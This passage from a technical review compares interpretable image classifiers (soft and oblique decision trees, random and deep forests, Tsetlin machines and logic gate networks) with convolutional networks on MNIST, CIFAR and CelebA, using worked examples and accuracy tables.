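pᵢ(x) = σ(β(x·wᵢ + bᵢ)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

where x is the image and β controls how sharp the decision is. With β = 1, a filter score of 2 sends the image right with probability 0.88. With β = 3, the probability is 0.998. The probability of reaching a leaf is the product of the probabilities along its path, and each leaf ℓ holds a fixed distribution Qˡ over the ten digits.

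Because all these probabilities change smoothly with the weights, gradient descent can train the whole tree at once. The quantity it reduces is, in words, the cross-entropy between each leaf's distribution and the target distribution T, weighted by the probability Pˡ of reaching that leaf:

−Σₗ Pˡ(x) Σₖ Tₖ log Qₖˡ

(The formula in the paper has another logarithm around the sum, which can't be right, because the sum is negative.) An additional penalty pushes each node to send about half of its images each way. Without it, some nodes sent almost everything to one side and stopped learning. The penalty halves with each level down, since a node near the bottom may receive images of only two digits, in unequal numbers.

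Frosst and Hinton used only the most probable leaf to choose the final label. Averaging over all the leaves was slightly more accurate, but it makes every prediction depend on every filter in the tree.

The best tree of depth 8, with 255 filters and 256 leaves, reached 94.45% accuracy on the MNIST test set when trained on the true labels. A small convolutional network reached 99.21%. A tree of the same depth was then trained by distillation, in which one model learns to imitate another's outputs, using a mixture of the true labels and the network's predictions. It reached 96.76%, roughly halfway between the other two.

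Distillation plausibly helps because the network's output carries more information than a label. If the network gives an image of a 3 a probability of 85% for "3" and 12% for "8", the tree learns that the image also resembles an 8. Distillation removed about 42% of the tree's errors without adding a node, so part of the accuracy gap came from the tree's training rather than its form. The tree still made four times as many errors as the network. The benefit also varies between datasets. On numerical measurements of printed letters, distillation raised a depth-9 tree's accuracy from 78.0% to 81.0%, compared with 95.9% for the networks used to train it.

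Following one path means applying eight filters, which takes 6,272 multiplications, fewer than the 7,840 in a linear digit classifier. Checking that the path is the most probable one can take more, because the most probable leaf may not be on the branch the root favours. For example, if the root gives the right branch a probability of 0.6 and the next node there splits evenly, each leaf on the right gets 0.3, while a leaf on the left could get 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36. In the worst case, a person would have to evaluate all 255 filters, which takes about 200,000 multiplications.

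Each filter is also a dense picture, unlike the sparse strokes of Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali. Frosst and Hinton show a filter near the bottom of a smaller tree, of depth 4, that distinguishes 3 from 8 by detecting the two areas of ink that would close the 3. *End-to-end Learning of Deterministic Decision Trees* (2017) also shows complete oblique trees of depth 4, in which only some filters have a recognisable structure.

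### Adding more trees

The usual way to make trees more accurate is to combine many of them. A random forest trains each tree on a different random sample of the images and considers only a random subset of the pixels at each node, typically 28 of the 784 on MNIST. The trees then make different mistakes, and averaging their outputs cancels many of those mistakes. In *Oracle-MNIST* (2022), a forest of 100 axis-aligned trees reached 97.1% accuracy on ordinary MNIST digits, over eight percentage points higher than Xiao and colleagues' best single tree.

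Adding trees soon stops improving accuracy. *Oracle-MNIST* reports 96.8% for 50 trees, and *Deep Forest* (Zhou and Feng, 2017) reports 96.80% for its baseline random forest of 2,000 trees.

Gradient boosting instead builds the trees in sequence, training each new tree to reduce the errors left by the combined outputs of the earlier ones. XGBoost and LightGBM, two widely used programs for this, normally add ten trees per round when there are ten classes. Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán replaced the usual axis-aligned trees with oblique ones, trained with a version of tree alternating optimisation.

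The table gives the number of internal nodes a person would have to inspect to read each whole model. For the boosted forests, this number is calculated by multiplying the number of trees by one less than the average number of leaves per tree.

| Model on MNIST | Trees | Internal nodes | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axis-aligned tree, depth 10, Xiao and colleagues | 1 | at most 1,023 | 87.3% |
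| Sparse oblique tree, Carreira-Perpiñán and Tavallali | 1 | 37 | 94.3% |
| Oblique tree, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán | 1 | about 200 | 95.8% |
| Distilled soft tree, Frosst and Hinton | 1 | 255 | 96.8% |
| Random forest, *Oracle-MNIST* | 100 | not stated | 97.1% |
| Boosted oblique trees, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán | 10 | about 2,100 | 97.7% |
| XGBoost, same paper | 1,000 | about 35,000 | 97.8% |
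| LightGBM, same paper | 10,000 | about 210,000 | 98.4% |
| Boosted oblique trees, same paper | 1,400 | about 46,000 | 98.5% |

Ten oblique trees are almost as accurate as a thousand axis-aligned ones, which leaves much less to read even though each oblique node contains more. The advantage mostly disappears among the most accurate models. The best oblique forest has an error of 1.55%, compared with 1.62% for LightGBM, a difference of seven digit images, but it has 7.2 million parameters to LightGBM's 642,000.

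The work for one prediction grows more slowly than the model, because each image takes only one path through each tree. The 1,000 XGBoost trees have a maximum depth of 6, so a prediction takes at most 6,000 comparisons, which a person making one per second could finish in an hour and forty minutes. That is slightly less than for a linear classifier. But the person would then have to add up a thousand small contributions, and no single rule would explain the label.

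A more recent paper, *Evaluating Black-Box Classifiers via Stable Adaptive Two-Sample Inference* (2026), reports 95% accuracy on MNIST for both a random forest and XGBoost, and 84% for logistic regression. All three accuracies are lower than usual, so they are more useful for comparing the methods with each other than with older results. The two forests differ widely on the paper's goodness-of-fit test, which gives a rejection radius of 0.15 for logistic regression, 0.12 for the random forest and only 0.014 for XGBoost. The paper classes forests as black boxes in its title, which is a fair description of how most people use them.

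### Forests that use the layout of the image

Like linear classifiers, all the forests described so far ignore which pixels are neighbours. Two groups of researchers tried to fix this without using a neural network.

Zhou and Feng's deep forest moves windows of several sizes across the image. A 7×7 window, for example, fits into an MNIST image at 484 positions. Two forests classify each window, and each forest outputs ten class probabilities, which gives 9,680 numbers for that window size. During training, every window takes the label of the whole image, even if it contains only background. The probabilities then pass through a cascade of levels, each with eight forests of 500 trees. Each level adds its class probabilities to the input of the next, and the cascade stops growing when another level no longer improves accuracy on held-out training images.

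This deep forest reached 99.26% on MNIST, slightly above the 99.05% that a modernised LeNet-5, a convolutional network, reached in the same experiments. The best single convolutional network is about half a percentage point more accurate than the forest. Without the windows, the cascade reached 98.02%, so using the layout of the image removed more than 60% of its errors.

Zhou and Feng's cascade of forests is very hard to interpret. With the default settings, the model uses 3,000 trees for its three window sizes and another 4,000 for each level of the cascade, so even the smallest version has 7,000. The cascade's tests also don't use pixels directly. A node might check whether an earlier forest gave "7" a probability above 0.3 in a certain window, and that probability is itself an average over 500 trees. A reader can inspect every calculation, but hardly anyone could say what the later nodes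 mean. Zhou and Feng's main aim was to find out whether deep learning requires differentiable parts such as neural layers, rather than to build a readable model.

*Manifold Oblique Random Forests* (Perry, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a smaller change that keeps each node readable. At each node, the algorithm samples random rectangles of neighbouring pixels, adds up the brightness in each one and keeps the rectangle and threshold that best separate the classes. *Sparse Projection Oblique Randomer Forests* (2015) describes an earlier version of the idea. A test on a rectangle tolerates small shifts. The stroke that moved off column 14 in the earlier example would stay inside a rectangle covering columns 12 to 18, and the total would not change.

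On MNIST, this method was more accurate than every other algorithm that Perry and colleagues tried except a convolutional network. In a simulated task with horizontal and vertical bars, it also needed smaller trees than the forests that ignored layout. It still used 500 trees. Perry and colleagues claim that it remains interpretable, and their evidence is a map of how often the forest uses each pixel. The map is smooth and leaves out the empty background, but it doesn't show how the forest uses those pixels to classify an image.

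### From digits to photographs

On CIFAR-10, even thousands of trees leave a large gap. Zhou and Feng report these test accuracies:

| Model on CIFAR-10 | Test accuracy | Gap to ResNet in points |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.32% | 56.3 |
| Random forest | 50.17% | 43.4 |
| Deep forest, default settings | 61.78% | 31.8 |
| Deep forest, five window sizes | 63.37% | 30.2 |
| Deep forest with boosted trees in the last level | 69.00% | 24.6 |
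| AlexNet | 83.00% | 10.6 |
| ResNet | 93.57% | – |

Zhou and Feng describe each image as 8,192 numbers based on eight grey levels, rather than the usual 3,072 colour values. Their inputs may therefore differ a little from those in other experiments, but the ranking is still clear. A random forest gains 13 points over a linear classifier, and windows and cascades gain up to 19 more, but the best deep forest still makes nearly five times as many errors as the ResNet. Zhou and Feng found that larger deep forests tended to do better and said they lacked the computing power to go further.

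The amount of training data also affects how forests compare with networks. Xu, Kinfu and colleagues (2021), in *When are Deep Networks really better than Decision Forests*, trained random forests and convolutional networks on subsets of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with at most 10,000 images. Forests did better with few images, but networks overtook them as the number grew. The full CIFAR-10 training set has 50,000 images, which gives networks an advantage.

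Researchers often stop training trees on raw pixels when the photographs are harder to classify. For CIFAR-100, Gabidolla and Carreira-Perpiñán gave their forests 512 features from VGG16, a pretrained convolutional network. Their boosted oblique forest reached 73.4% accuracy, but the network had already turned the pixels into features that no one can read. *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees* (2021) also applies trees to network features.

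## Tsetlin machines, which vote with logical rules

Like a decision tree, a Tsetlin machine learns if-then rules about pixels, but it checks every rule on every image. The rules that match add or subtract votes for a class. Ole-Christoffer Granmo, a computer scientist at the University of Agder in Norway, introduced the method in 2018. It is named after Michael Tsetlin, who described its simplest component in 1961.

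The machine accepts only bits, so the image needs binarising first. It uses each bit and its opposite as statements, called literals, such as "this pixel is ink" and "this pixel is blank". A black-and-white MNIST digit has 1,568 literals. A clause joins some literals with AND, so it matches an image only if all the literals it joins are true.

Each class has its own clauses. Half are positive and add a vote for the class when they match, and the other half are negative and subtract one. The total for a class is

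v = Σⱼ Cⱼ⁺(x) − Σⱼ Cⱼ⁻(x)

where each C is 1 if the clause matches image x and 0 if it doesn't. The class with the highest total wins. Later versions also give each clause a whole-number weight, so that one clause can replace several identical ones.

The last step is a linear classifier whose inputs are clauses instead of pixels. The clauses make it more powerful, because joining bits with AND is the same as multiplying them. A clause with ten literals multiplies ten bits, while a quadratic classifier multiplies pixels two at a time.

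### How a machine learns a clause

Every literal in every clause has its own Tsetlin automaton, a counter that runs from 1 to 2N. The clause includes the literal if the counter is above N and excludes it otherwise. Training moves these counters up or down one step at a time.

A positive clause receives Type I feedback from images of its own class. If the clause matches, each true literal's counter goes up by one, and each false literal's counter goes down by one with probability 1/s, where s is a number the researcher picks. If the clause doesn't match, each counter goes down by one with probability 1/s.

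Type II feedback comes from images of other classes and has an effect only if the clause wrongly matches the image. It then raises the counter of every false literal by one. Once one of these literals enters the clause, the clause no longer matches that image. Negative clauses get the same two kinds of feedback with the classes swapped. *Coalesced Multi-Output Tsetlin Machines with Clause Sharing* (Glimsdal and Granmo, 2021) describes the possible updates as memorising, forgetting and invalidating.

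For example, take a positive clause for the digit 1 that covers a patch of 3×3 pixels. The patch has 18 literals, and with N = 3, a literal is in the clause if its counter is at 4 or more. At first, the clause requires ink in the top middle and in the centre. The machine then sees two training patches, with 1 for ink:

| Row | Patch from a 1 | Patch from a 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |
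| Middle | 0 1 0 | 1 1 1 |
| Bottom | 0 1 0 | 0 1 0 |

The clause matches both patches, so the 1 triggers Type I feedback and the 4 triggers Type II. Some of the counters change like this:

| Literal | At the start | After the 1 | After the 4 | In the final clause? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top middle is ink | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Centre is ink | 4 | 5 | 5 | yes |
| Bottom middle is ink | 3 | 4 | 4 | yes |
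| Middle left is blank | 2 | 3 | 4 | yes |
| Middle right is blank | 1 | 2 | 3 | no |
| Top left is blank | 1 | 2 | 2 | no |

Training on the 1 adds the bottom of the stroke to the clause, and training on the 4 adds a condition that rules out the 4's crossbar. The final clause matches a vertical stroke with nothing to the left of its middle. If most 1s in the training set did not match, random forgetting would gradually remove conditions until more did. A larger value of the parameter s makes forgetting rarer and clauses more specific.

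With these rules alone, many clauses could learn the same common pattern. The researcher therefore sets a target T for the vote total v, which the machine limits to the range from −T to T. Each clause then receives feedback with probability (T − v)/2T when an image belongs to the class, and (T + v)/2T when it doesn't. With T = 4 and v = 2, an image that belongs to the class updates a quarter of the clauses on average. At v = 4 it updates none, so the remaining training goes to images that don't yet have enough votes.

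Some proofs show that this process finds the right rule for simple logical functions. *Convergence Analysis of Tsetlin Machines under Noise-Free and Noisy Training Conditions* (Zhang, Jiao and Granmo, 2026) extends the analysis from functions of two bits to k bits. Recognising a handwritten digit is much messier than learning these functions.

### Testing a clause at every position

A clause that covers a whole image is as sensitive to small shifts as a decision tree. *The Convolutional Tsetlin Machine* (Granmo, Glimsdal and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by making each clause cover only a small window. For MNIST, the window is 10×10 pixels and fits into the image at 361 positions. The machine tests the clause at every position, and the clause counts as matching the image if it matches at least one. During training, the machine updates the clause using one of the matching windows, chosen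 at random.

Position still matters for digits, so each patch also comes with its coordinates, written as bits such as "the column is greater than 8". A clause can include these bits like any others. One learned clause for the digit 0 describes the upper right of the ring and applies only in columns 9 to 17 and rows 1 to 6. It therefore still matches if the curve moves a good deal, but not if the same curve appears at the bottom of the image.

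The ordinary machine reached 98.57% on MNIST, and the convolutional one averaged 99.33% over the last 100 rounds of training. Its accuracy depends on the number of clauses. Glimsdal and Granmo tested a version in which all classes share one pool of clauses and each clause has a separate positive or negative weight for each class.

| Clauses per class | MNIST, separate clauses | MNIST, shared clauses | Fashion-MNIST, separate | Fashion-MNIST, shared |
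|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 97.86% | 98.33% | 82.33% | 86.79% |
| 250 | 98.82% | 99.03% | 88.25% | 88.0% |
| 1,000 | 99.14% | 99.18% | 89.42% | 89.83% |
| 8,000 | 99.33% | 99.29% | 91.18% | 91.18% |

Sharing helps most when there are few clauses. With 50 clauses per class, or 500 in total, the shared version is already more accurate on MNIST than a random forest of 100 trees.

The most frequently quoted results, 99.4% on MNIST and 91.5% on Fashion-MNIST, are peaks. They slightly overstate accuracy because they come from the training rounds that did best on the test set. The averages are fairer. On MNIST, the average is 0.42 points below the best single convolutional network, or 67 wrong digits compared with 25. On Fashion-MNIST, the average is 5.7 points below the network that scored 96.91%.

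Recent reruns gave slightly lower accuracy. *torchtsetlin* (2026), which describes new software for training these machines, reports 99.11% for the convolutional version on MNIST and 90.06% on Fashion-MNIST. It also shows that the choice of training round can matter, because on one benchmark another library's machine reached 97.5% by the sixth round and then fell to 10.49%. That library normally restores the best round, but this feature was switched off for the comparison.

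### Colour photographs

Progress on CIFAR-10 has been slower. The best result in a 2020 master's thesis by Mathisen and Smørvik was 60.7%, with a convolutional machine. *Drop Clause* (Sharma, Yadav and colleagues, 2021; conference version 2023) raised the accuracy to 75.1% by switching off a random half of the clauses in each round of training, which forces the remaining clauses to learn other patterns. The same machine reached 69.3% without this technique. Dropping a quarter of the clauses gave 99.45% on MNIST and 92.5% on Fashion-MNIST, the highest accuracies for Tsetlin machines on those datasets in this report.

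Sharma and colleagues used 60,000 clauses but only one bit for each colour value, and suggested that the lost colour information might explain the remaining gap to neural networks. A thermometer code with eight thresholds keeps more of this information by turning each colour value into eight bits, each of which records whether the value exceeds one threshold. A CIFAR image then has 24,576 bits instead of 3,072.

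In *TMComposites*, Granmo (2023) combined machines that each received the image in a different binary form. He divided each machine's vote totals by their range, to make machines with different numbers of clauses comparable, and then added the results. Suppose one machine's totals have a range of 100, and it gives "cat" 20 and "dog" 10. Another machine's totals have a range of 1,000, and it gives "cat" 0 and "dog" 300. After division and addition, "cat" has 0.2 and "dog" has 0.4, so the image is labelled "dog" because the second machine's margin is larger. This composite of four machines also reached 75.1%, with far fewer clauses in each machine.

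Grønningsæter, Smørvik and Granmo (2024), in *An Optimized Toolbox for Advanced Image Processing with Tsetlin Machine Composites*, extended the idea to 22 machines and seven binarisation methods and reached 82.8% accuracy. Some of these methods do more than binarise the image. For each method, the table gives the accuracy of the best single machine that used it, with 64,000 clauses.

| Method | What each bit records | Hand-designed feature? | Best single machine |
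|---|---|---|---|
| Colour thermometer | Whether a colour value exceeds one of several evenly spaced thresholds | no | 75.4% |
| Adaptive colour thermometer | The same, with thresholds fitted to the image's pixel values | no | 73.3% |
| Adaptive Gaussian threshold | Whether a value exceeds a weighted average of its neighbourhood, less a constant | borderline | 70.3% |
| Adaptive mean threshold | The same, with an unweighted average | borderline | 70.2% |
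| Histogram of oriented gradients | Whether an edge direction is strong enough in one part of the image | yes | 68.5% |
| Otsu's threshold | Whether a value exceeds the threshold that best splits a colour channel into dark and bright | no | 65.7% |
| Canny edge detection | Whether a pixel lies on an edge | yes | 62.4% |

Two of the seven methods are clearly hand-designed features, and four of the 22 machines use them. The two adaptive thresholding methods only compare pixels with thresholds, so they fit the definition of raw pixels, but comparing a pixel with its surroundings is close to applying a simple edge filter. Granmo and colleagues and Sharma and colleagues also used the Gaussian version, so this reservation also applies to their results, including those on MNIST.

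The strongest individual machine used plain colour thermometers, so a single machine doesn't need hand-designed features to be accurate. Those features may still help the composite, because machines that use them make different mistakes. With only 2,000 clauses per machine, the composite reached 79.5%, although none of its members exceeded 65.4%. Grønningsæter and colleagues don't report a composite without the four machines that use hand-designed features, so it isn't clear how much of the 82.8% depends on them.

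The results also partly support the explanation about lost colour. At 64,000 clauses, thermometers beat one-bit Gaussian thresholds by about five points, but they are still 18 points below ResNet-110's 93.6%. Neither paper combines thermometers with dropped clauses, which might do better than either technique alone. The composite is 10.8 points below ResNet-110 and about level with the 83% that Zhou and Feng reported for AlexNet, but it needs at least 1.4 million clauses, too many to realistically read each one.

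*Uncertainty Quantification in the Tsetlin Machine* (Helin, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) reports 65% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for a smaller machine, with 2,000 clauses per class, 3×3 windows and colour thermometers. Each clause could contain at most 64 literals.

They also worked out how to turn votes into probabilities. Suppose that a share p of the images that look like x belong to the class. Feedback pushes the total v up in proportion to p(T − v) and down in proportion to (1 − p)(T + v). The two balance when v = T(2p − 1), which gives

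p = ½(1 + v/T)

A total of T/2 therefore corresponds to a probability of 75%. For CIFAR-10, this formula made the machine look too confident, because several classes could have high totals at once. Helin and colleagues divided the winner's score by the sum of all the classes' scores. Of the 10,000 test images, 1,231 then scored at least 0.6, and the machine labelled 93.2% of these correctly. This is useful if a person can label the uncertain images, but here they would have to label almost nine in ten.

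CIFAR-100 is much harder for Tsetlin machines. Sharma and colleagues report 45.2% with dropped clauses and 35.5% without, and list 59.5% for a Maxout network from 2013. The ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet reaches 86.9%, almost 42 points above the better Tsetlin result. Granmo's composite added nine points to its members' accuracy on CIFAR-100, again with some help from edge histograms. Granmo and colleagues named ImageNet as a future goal in 2019, but there still seems to be no published result. *Autonomous Collaborative Learning Among an Ensemble of Tsetlin Machines with Consensus-Based Inference* (2026) reproduces an older comparison on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST.

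### Turning clauses into pictures

Shende, Granmo and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Transparent Logic-Based Classification Using a Multi-Task Convolutional Tsetlin Machine*, tried larger colour images and a way of displaying what the clauses had learned. They tested their machine on CelebA, a collection of over 200,000 celebrity photographs, where it classified each face by several yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the person was smiling. It used 25,000 shared clauses and reached an F1 score of 86.56%, compared with 88.07% for ResNet-50. The F1 score combines the share of "yes" answers that are right with the share of true cases found. The gap in plain accuracy was 2.3 points.

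That is much closer than on CIFAR-10, but the task was also easier for the machine. Shende and colleagues used 7 of the 40 attributes, chosen to have about as many "yes" as "no" answers, so guessing would be right about half the time. The faces were also aligned, so eyes and mouths appeared in roughly the same places, much as digits are centred in MNIST.

They left out the other attributes because the machine was very sensitive to uneven classes. Glimsdal and Granmo had called the shared-clause design highly robust to this problem. It did better than separate clauses on a deliberately uneven version of CIFAR-10, but its F1 score was zero for ships and trucks, which had 20 and 10 training images.

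To explain one decision, the method finds every patch that matches a positively weighted clause and draws the clause's literals on the image there. For example, if the clause for a vertical stroke has weight 3, each of its three ink pixels gets +3, and the pixel that must be blank gets −3. Summing over all matching clauses gives a picture of the pixel values that counted in favour of the class. This picture is more informative than an ordinary neural network heatmap, which shows only which regions mattered.

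A picture of a whole class is harder to make because a clause can match in many places. During training, the program counts how often each clause matches at each position. It then draws the clause at every position its coordinates allow, with more weight where it matched more often. On MNIST, the result looks like a digit surrounded by the areas that should be blank. On CelebA, "smiling" and "high cheekbones" produce nearly the same picture, which suggests that the machine uses similar evidence for both.

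On MNIST, Shende and colleagues' machine reached 98.5% accuracy with 2,500 clauses. Glimsdal and Granmo's machine reached 99.03% with the same number of clauses and the same T and s. One difference is that Shende and colleagues used a single brightness threshold for all pixels, while Glimsdal and Granmo used local thresholds, which may have added about half a percentage point.

The pictures leave out a lot of the logic. Adding a clause that requires pixels A and B to one that requires C and D gives the same picture as adding a clause that requires A and C to one that requires B and D. The pictures also omit the negative clauses, which can matter a lot. When Helin and colleagues examined their machine's votes on a photograph of a ship, they found many clauses voting against the animal classes and less evidence for any particular class.

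## Networks of logic gates

A Tsetlin machine joins bits with AND and then counts votes. A network of logic gates also starts with binarised pixels and ends with a count, but it can apply many layers of AND, OR, XOR and other operations in between. Each gate takes two bits and outputs one, which gates in the next layer receive as input. The finished network is a digital circuit that a chip can run directly.

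*Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) showed how to train such circuits. The aim was mainly speed, and one of the paper's networks labels over a million MNIST digits per second on a single processor core. Later papers mostly have the same priority, so they compare networks by gate count, chip area and delay, and say little about whether a person could follow one.

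### How a gate learns its function

Two bits have four possible combinations, and a gate outputs 0 or 1 for each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 different gates. Besides AND, OR and XOR, they include gates that pass on one input and gates that always output the same bit. In the 2022 networks, the wires are random and never change, so training only determines which of the 16 functions each gate computes.

Gradient descent can't make that choice directly, because swapping one gate for another is a jump rather than a gradual change. The method therefore makes two things gradual during training. It replaces each bit with a number between 0 and 1, which stands for the probability that the bit is 1. If two independent inputs have probabilities a and b, each gate has a simple formula for the probability that it outputs 1:

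| Gate | Formula | Output for a = 0.9, b = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | ab | 0.72 |
| A OR B | a + b − ab | 0.98 |
| A XOR B (exactly one is 1) | a + b − 2ab | 0.26 |
| A AND NOT B | a − ab | 0.18 |
| Pass on A | a | 0.90 |

The gate itself also becomes a mixture of all 16 functions. It has 16 learned numbers wᵢ, and a formula called the softmax turns them into shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(wᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ), output = Σᵢ pᵢ fᵢ(a, b)

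where fᵢ is the formula for the i-th function. After training, each gate keeps only the function with the largest share, and every value becomes a bit again. Most gates have nearly settled on one function by then, so on MNIST this step (discretisation) costs less than 0.1 points of accuracy.

For example, a tree of three gates could read a patch of 2×2 pixels. Gate 1 reads the top two pixels, gate 2 reads the bottom two, and gate 3 reads the outputs of gates 1 and 2. Partway through training, gate 1 might be 60% XOR, 30% AND and 10% OR, gate 2 might be 80% XOR and 20% AND, and gate 3 might be 70% AND and 30% OR.

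If the patch has ink only on the left, gate 1 receives 1 and 0. XOR and OR give 1 and AND gives 0, so the gate outputs 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7. Gate 2 also receives 1 and 0, and outputs 0.8. Gate 3 receives these two outputs. AND gives 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and OR gives 0.7 + 0.8 − 0.56 = 0.94, so gate 3 outputs 0.7 × 0.56 + 0.3 × 0.94 = 0.674.

| Patch | Top row | Bottom row | Gate 1 | Gate 2 | Gate 3 | Gate 3 after discretisation |
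|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left bar | 1 0 | 1 0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.674 | 1 |
| Diagonal | 1 0 | 0 1 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.674 | 1 |
| Top bar | 1 1 | 0 0 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.12 | 0 |
| All ink | 1 1 | 1 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.212 | 0 |

If the network needs a higher output for the left bar, training moves some of gate 3's share from AND to OR, because OR gives the larger value. If it needs a lower output for the solid patch, training moves the share back. After discretisation, the gates are XOR, XOR and AND, and the tree has a clear meaning: each row contains exactly one pixel of ink. (A single XOR gate on the top two pixels is enough to separate the vertical from the horizontal bars that defeat every linear classifier.)

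### From output bits to a label

The last layer has many gates for each class, because with one gate per class, several classes would often tie. With 1,000 outputs and ten classes, each class has 100 outputs, and the network chooses the class with the most 1s. If 71 of the outputs for "3" are 1 and the next-highest class, "8", has 64, the network labels the image "3". Each 1 counts in favour of a class, whereas in a Tsetlin machine some votes count against one.

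On black-and-white MNIST digits, Petersen and colleagues reached 98.47% accuracy with 384,000 gates. On CIFAR-10, a network of 512,000 gates reached 57.39%, and one with ten times as many reached only 62.14%. An ordinary fully connected network scored 50.79% with the same coarse colours as the 512,000-gate network. The best fully connected networks they list, which used full colour and more elaborate training, scored 65.8% to 74.3%.

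Random wiring works poorly on photographs. Most gates in the first layer compare two pixels from unrelated parts of the picture, and a gate that learns to detect a useful pattern in one place can't detect it elsewhere.

### Gate trees as filters

Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024), in *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, fixed this by using small trees of gates as filters. For CIFAR-10, each tree has seven gates in three levels and reads eight bits from a 3×3 window. The network applies the same tree at every position, as a convolutional network does with its filters. Each tree's eight inputs are still chosen at random, but they now all come from the same small window.

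After each layer of trees, the network combines the outputs from four neighbouring positions with OR, so the result is 1 if the tree output 1 at any of them. This makes the network less sensitive to small shifts. Repeated ORs could turn nearly every bit into a 1, but the trees learned during training to output 1 less often, which prevented this.

The third change is to the starting point of training. For any pair of input bits, exactly 8 of the 16 functions output 1, so a gate that mixes all 16 equally always outputs 0.5. The older networks started with random mixtures fairly close to this, and information about the image was lost after a few layers. The training signal passing back through the network also shrank to 10–20% of its size at each gate, so at most 0.0064% remained after six gates.

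With residual initialisation, each gate instead starts with about 90% of its weight on passing on input A. A 1 leaves the gate as roughly 0.95 and a 0 as roughly 0.05, so information about the image survives many layers. Training can replace the pass-through gates where another function is more useful. Those that remain are wires, so they add no gates to the finished circuit.

To measure the effect of each choice, Petersen and colleagues changed one at a time in a network that reaches 84.99% on CIFAR-10:

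| Change | Accuracy | Points lost |
|---|---|---|
| Random instead of residual initialisation | 76.18% | 8.81 |
| One gate per filter instead of seven | 80.98% | 4.01 |
| No OR pooling | 81.45% | 3.54 |
| Each tree can read from eight channels instead of two | 83.53% | 1.46 |
| No weight decay | 83.94% | 1.05 |

The networks trained on CIFAR-10 come in five sizes. Their gate counts include a copy of each filter for every position, because the chip needs every copy, but a reader would have to study each filter only once.

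| Gates | Accuracy | Input | Learned from another network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 million | 60.38% | Thresholded pixels | no |
| 3.08 million | 71.01% | Thresholded pixels | no |
| 16.0 million | 80.17% | Edge and curvature detectors | yes |
| 28.9 million | 84.99% | Edge and curvature detectors | yes |
| 61.0 million | 86.29% | Edge and curvature detectors | yes |

People usually quote an accuracy of 86.29% for logic gate networks, 7.3 points below ResNet-110. But the three largest networks receive hand-designed features, the fixed edge and curvature detectors, and learned by distillation from an ordinary neural network. The best accuracy from raw pixels is 71.01%, 22.6 points below ResNet-110 and about four points below the best single Tsetlin machine with plain colour thermometers.

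The paper doesn't report how much the detectors and the teacher contribute, and the networks that use them are also larger and receive finer colour information. A later experiment suggests that size and finer colours explain little of the jump from 71% to 80%. In *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a similar network with slightly more filters than the 80.17% one and 31 thresholds per colour value, and it reached 68.56%. They mention neither detectors nor a teacher for CIFAR-10, but their training differed in other ways too, so the comparison isn't exact.

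On MNIST, the networks of Petersen and colleagues use one bit per pixel and no detectors. The largest, with 1.27 million gates, reached 99.35% accuracy, and the average over several training runs was 99.29%. That average is about the same as the convolutional Tsetlin machine's 99.33% average and 0.4 percentage points below the best single convolutional network.

### Learning the wires

The random wires waste many gates. Fojcik, Zioma and Armaitis (2025), in *LILogic Net*, made the wires learnable with a second softmax. Each gate input starts as a mixture of candidate wires, either a random handful or every output of the previous layer, and after training it keeps the one with the largest share. On MNIST, with 8,000 gates per layer and the same distorted training images for every network, the accuracies were:

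| Wires | 1 layer | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random and fixed | 91.48% | 94.83% | 96.83% | 97.69% |
| Learned, 32 candidates per input | 98.15% | 98.63% | 98.77% | 98.72% |
| Learned, all candidates | 98.45% | 98.62% | 97.87% | 96.81% |

A one-layer network with learned wires is more accurate than a four-layer network with random wires. The one-layer network is also easy to interpret. Each gate tests a condition on two pixels, such as whether one is ink and the other is blank, and each digit's score is the number of its 800 gates whose condition is true.

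All 16 gate formulas have the form c₀ + c₁a + c₂b + c₃ab, so each score is a quadratic function of the binarised pixels. Each score uses at most 800 of the 306,936 possible pixel pairs, and the network is more accurate than the 1998 quadratic classifier, which reached 96.7%. A person checking one gate per second would need two hours and 13 minutes to check a prediction. A linear classifier's prediction takes about as long to check, but the network makes fewer than a fifth as many mistakes.

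Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues (2026), in *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks*, also reached 98.45% with one layer of 8,000 gates, and 98.92% with two layers totalling 16,000 gates. These figures are the highest test accuracies during training, so they slightly overstate the networks' performance. Fojcik and colleagues report an average of 98.95% for 32,000 gates.

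Adding layers helped much less. Mommen and colleagues found that the most common gates in every layer except the last were those with a constant output, which carry no information about the image. Removing these gates, along with other changes to the training, kept networks of up to ten layers stable, but accuracy on MNIST levelled off after about three.

Learned wires have helped less with photographs. On CIFAR-10, the best network of Fojcik and colleagues reached 60.98% accuracy with 256,000 gates. That is one-twentieth of the 5.12 million gates in the 2022 network, but the accuracy is no better than that network's 62.14%. These networks still do not reuse filters across the image.

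### Why wider networks stop improving

Adding filters to each layer usually makes an ordinary convolutional network more accurate. Park and colleagues found that adding filters soon stops helping convolutional gate networks, and they measured how much the filters differ to find out why.

Park and colleagues compare two trees gate by gate, counting the input combinations for which the gates give different outputs. XOR and OR differ only when both inputs are 1, so their distance is 1. XOR and AND differ in three of the four cases, so their distance is 3. The distance between two trees is the sum over their seven gates, which would average 14 if all the gates were random. In the trained networks, the average distance fell from 3.05 with 128 filters in the first layer to 1.86 with 512. They conclude that much of the added width is redundant.

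However, the measure ignores the wiring, so two trees with identical gates have a distance of zero even if they take different pixels as input and detect different things. Residual initialisation also starts every gate as the same function, which keeps the distances small. The result shows that wider networks use a less varied set of gates, but it probably overstates how many filters are true duplicates.

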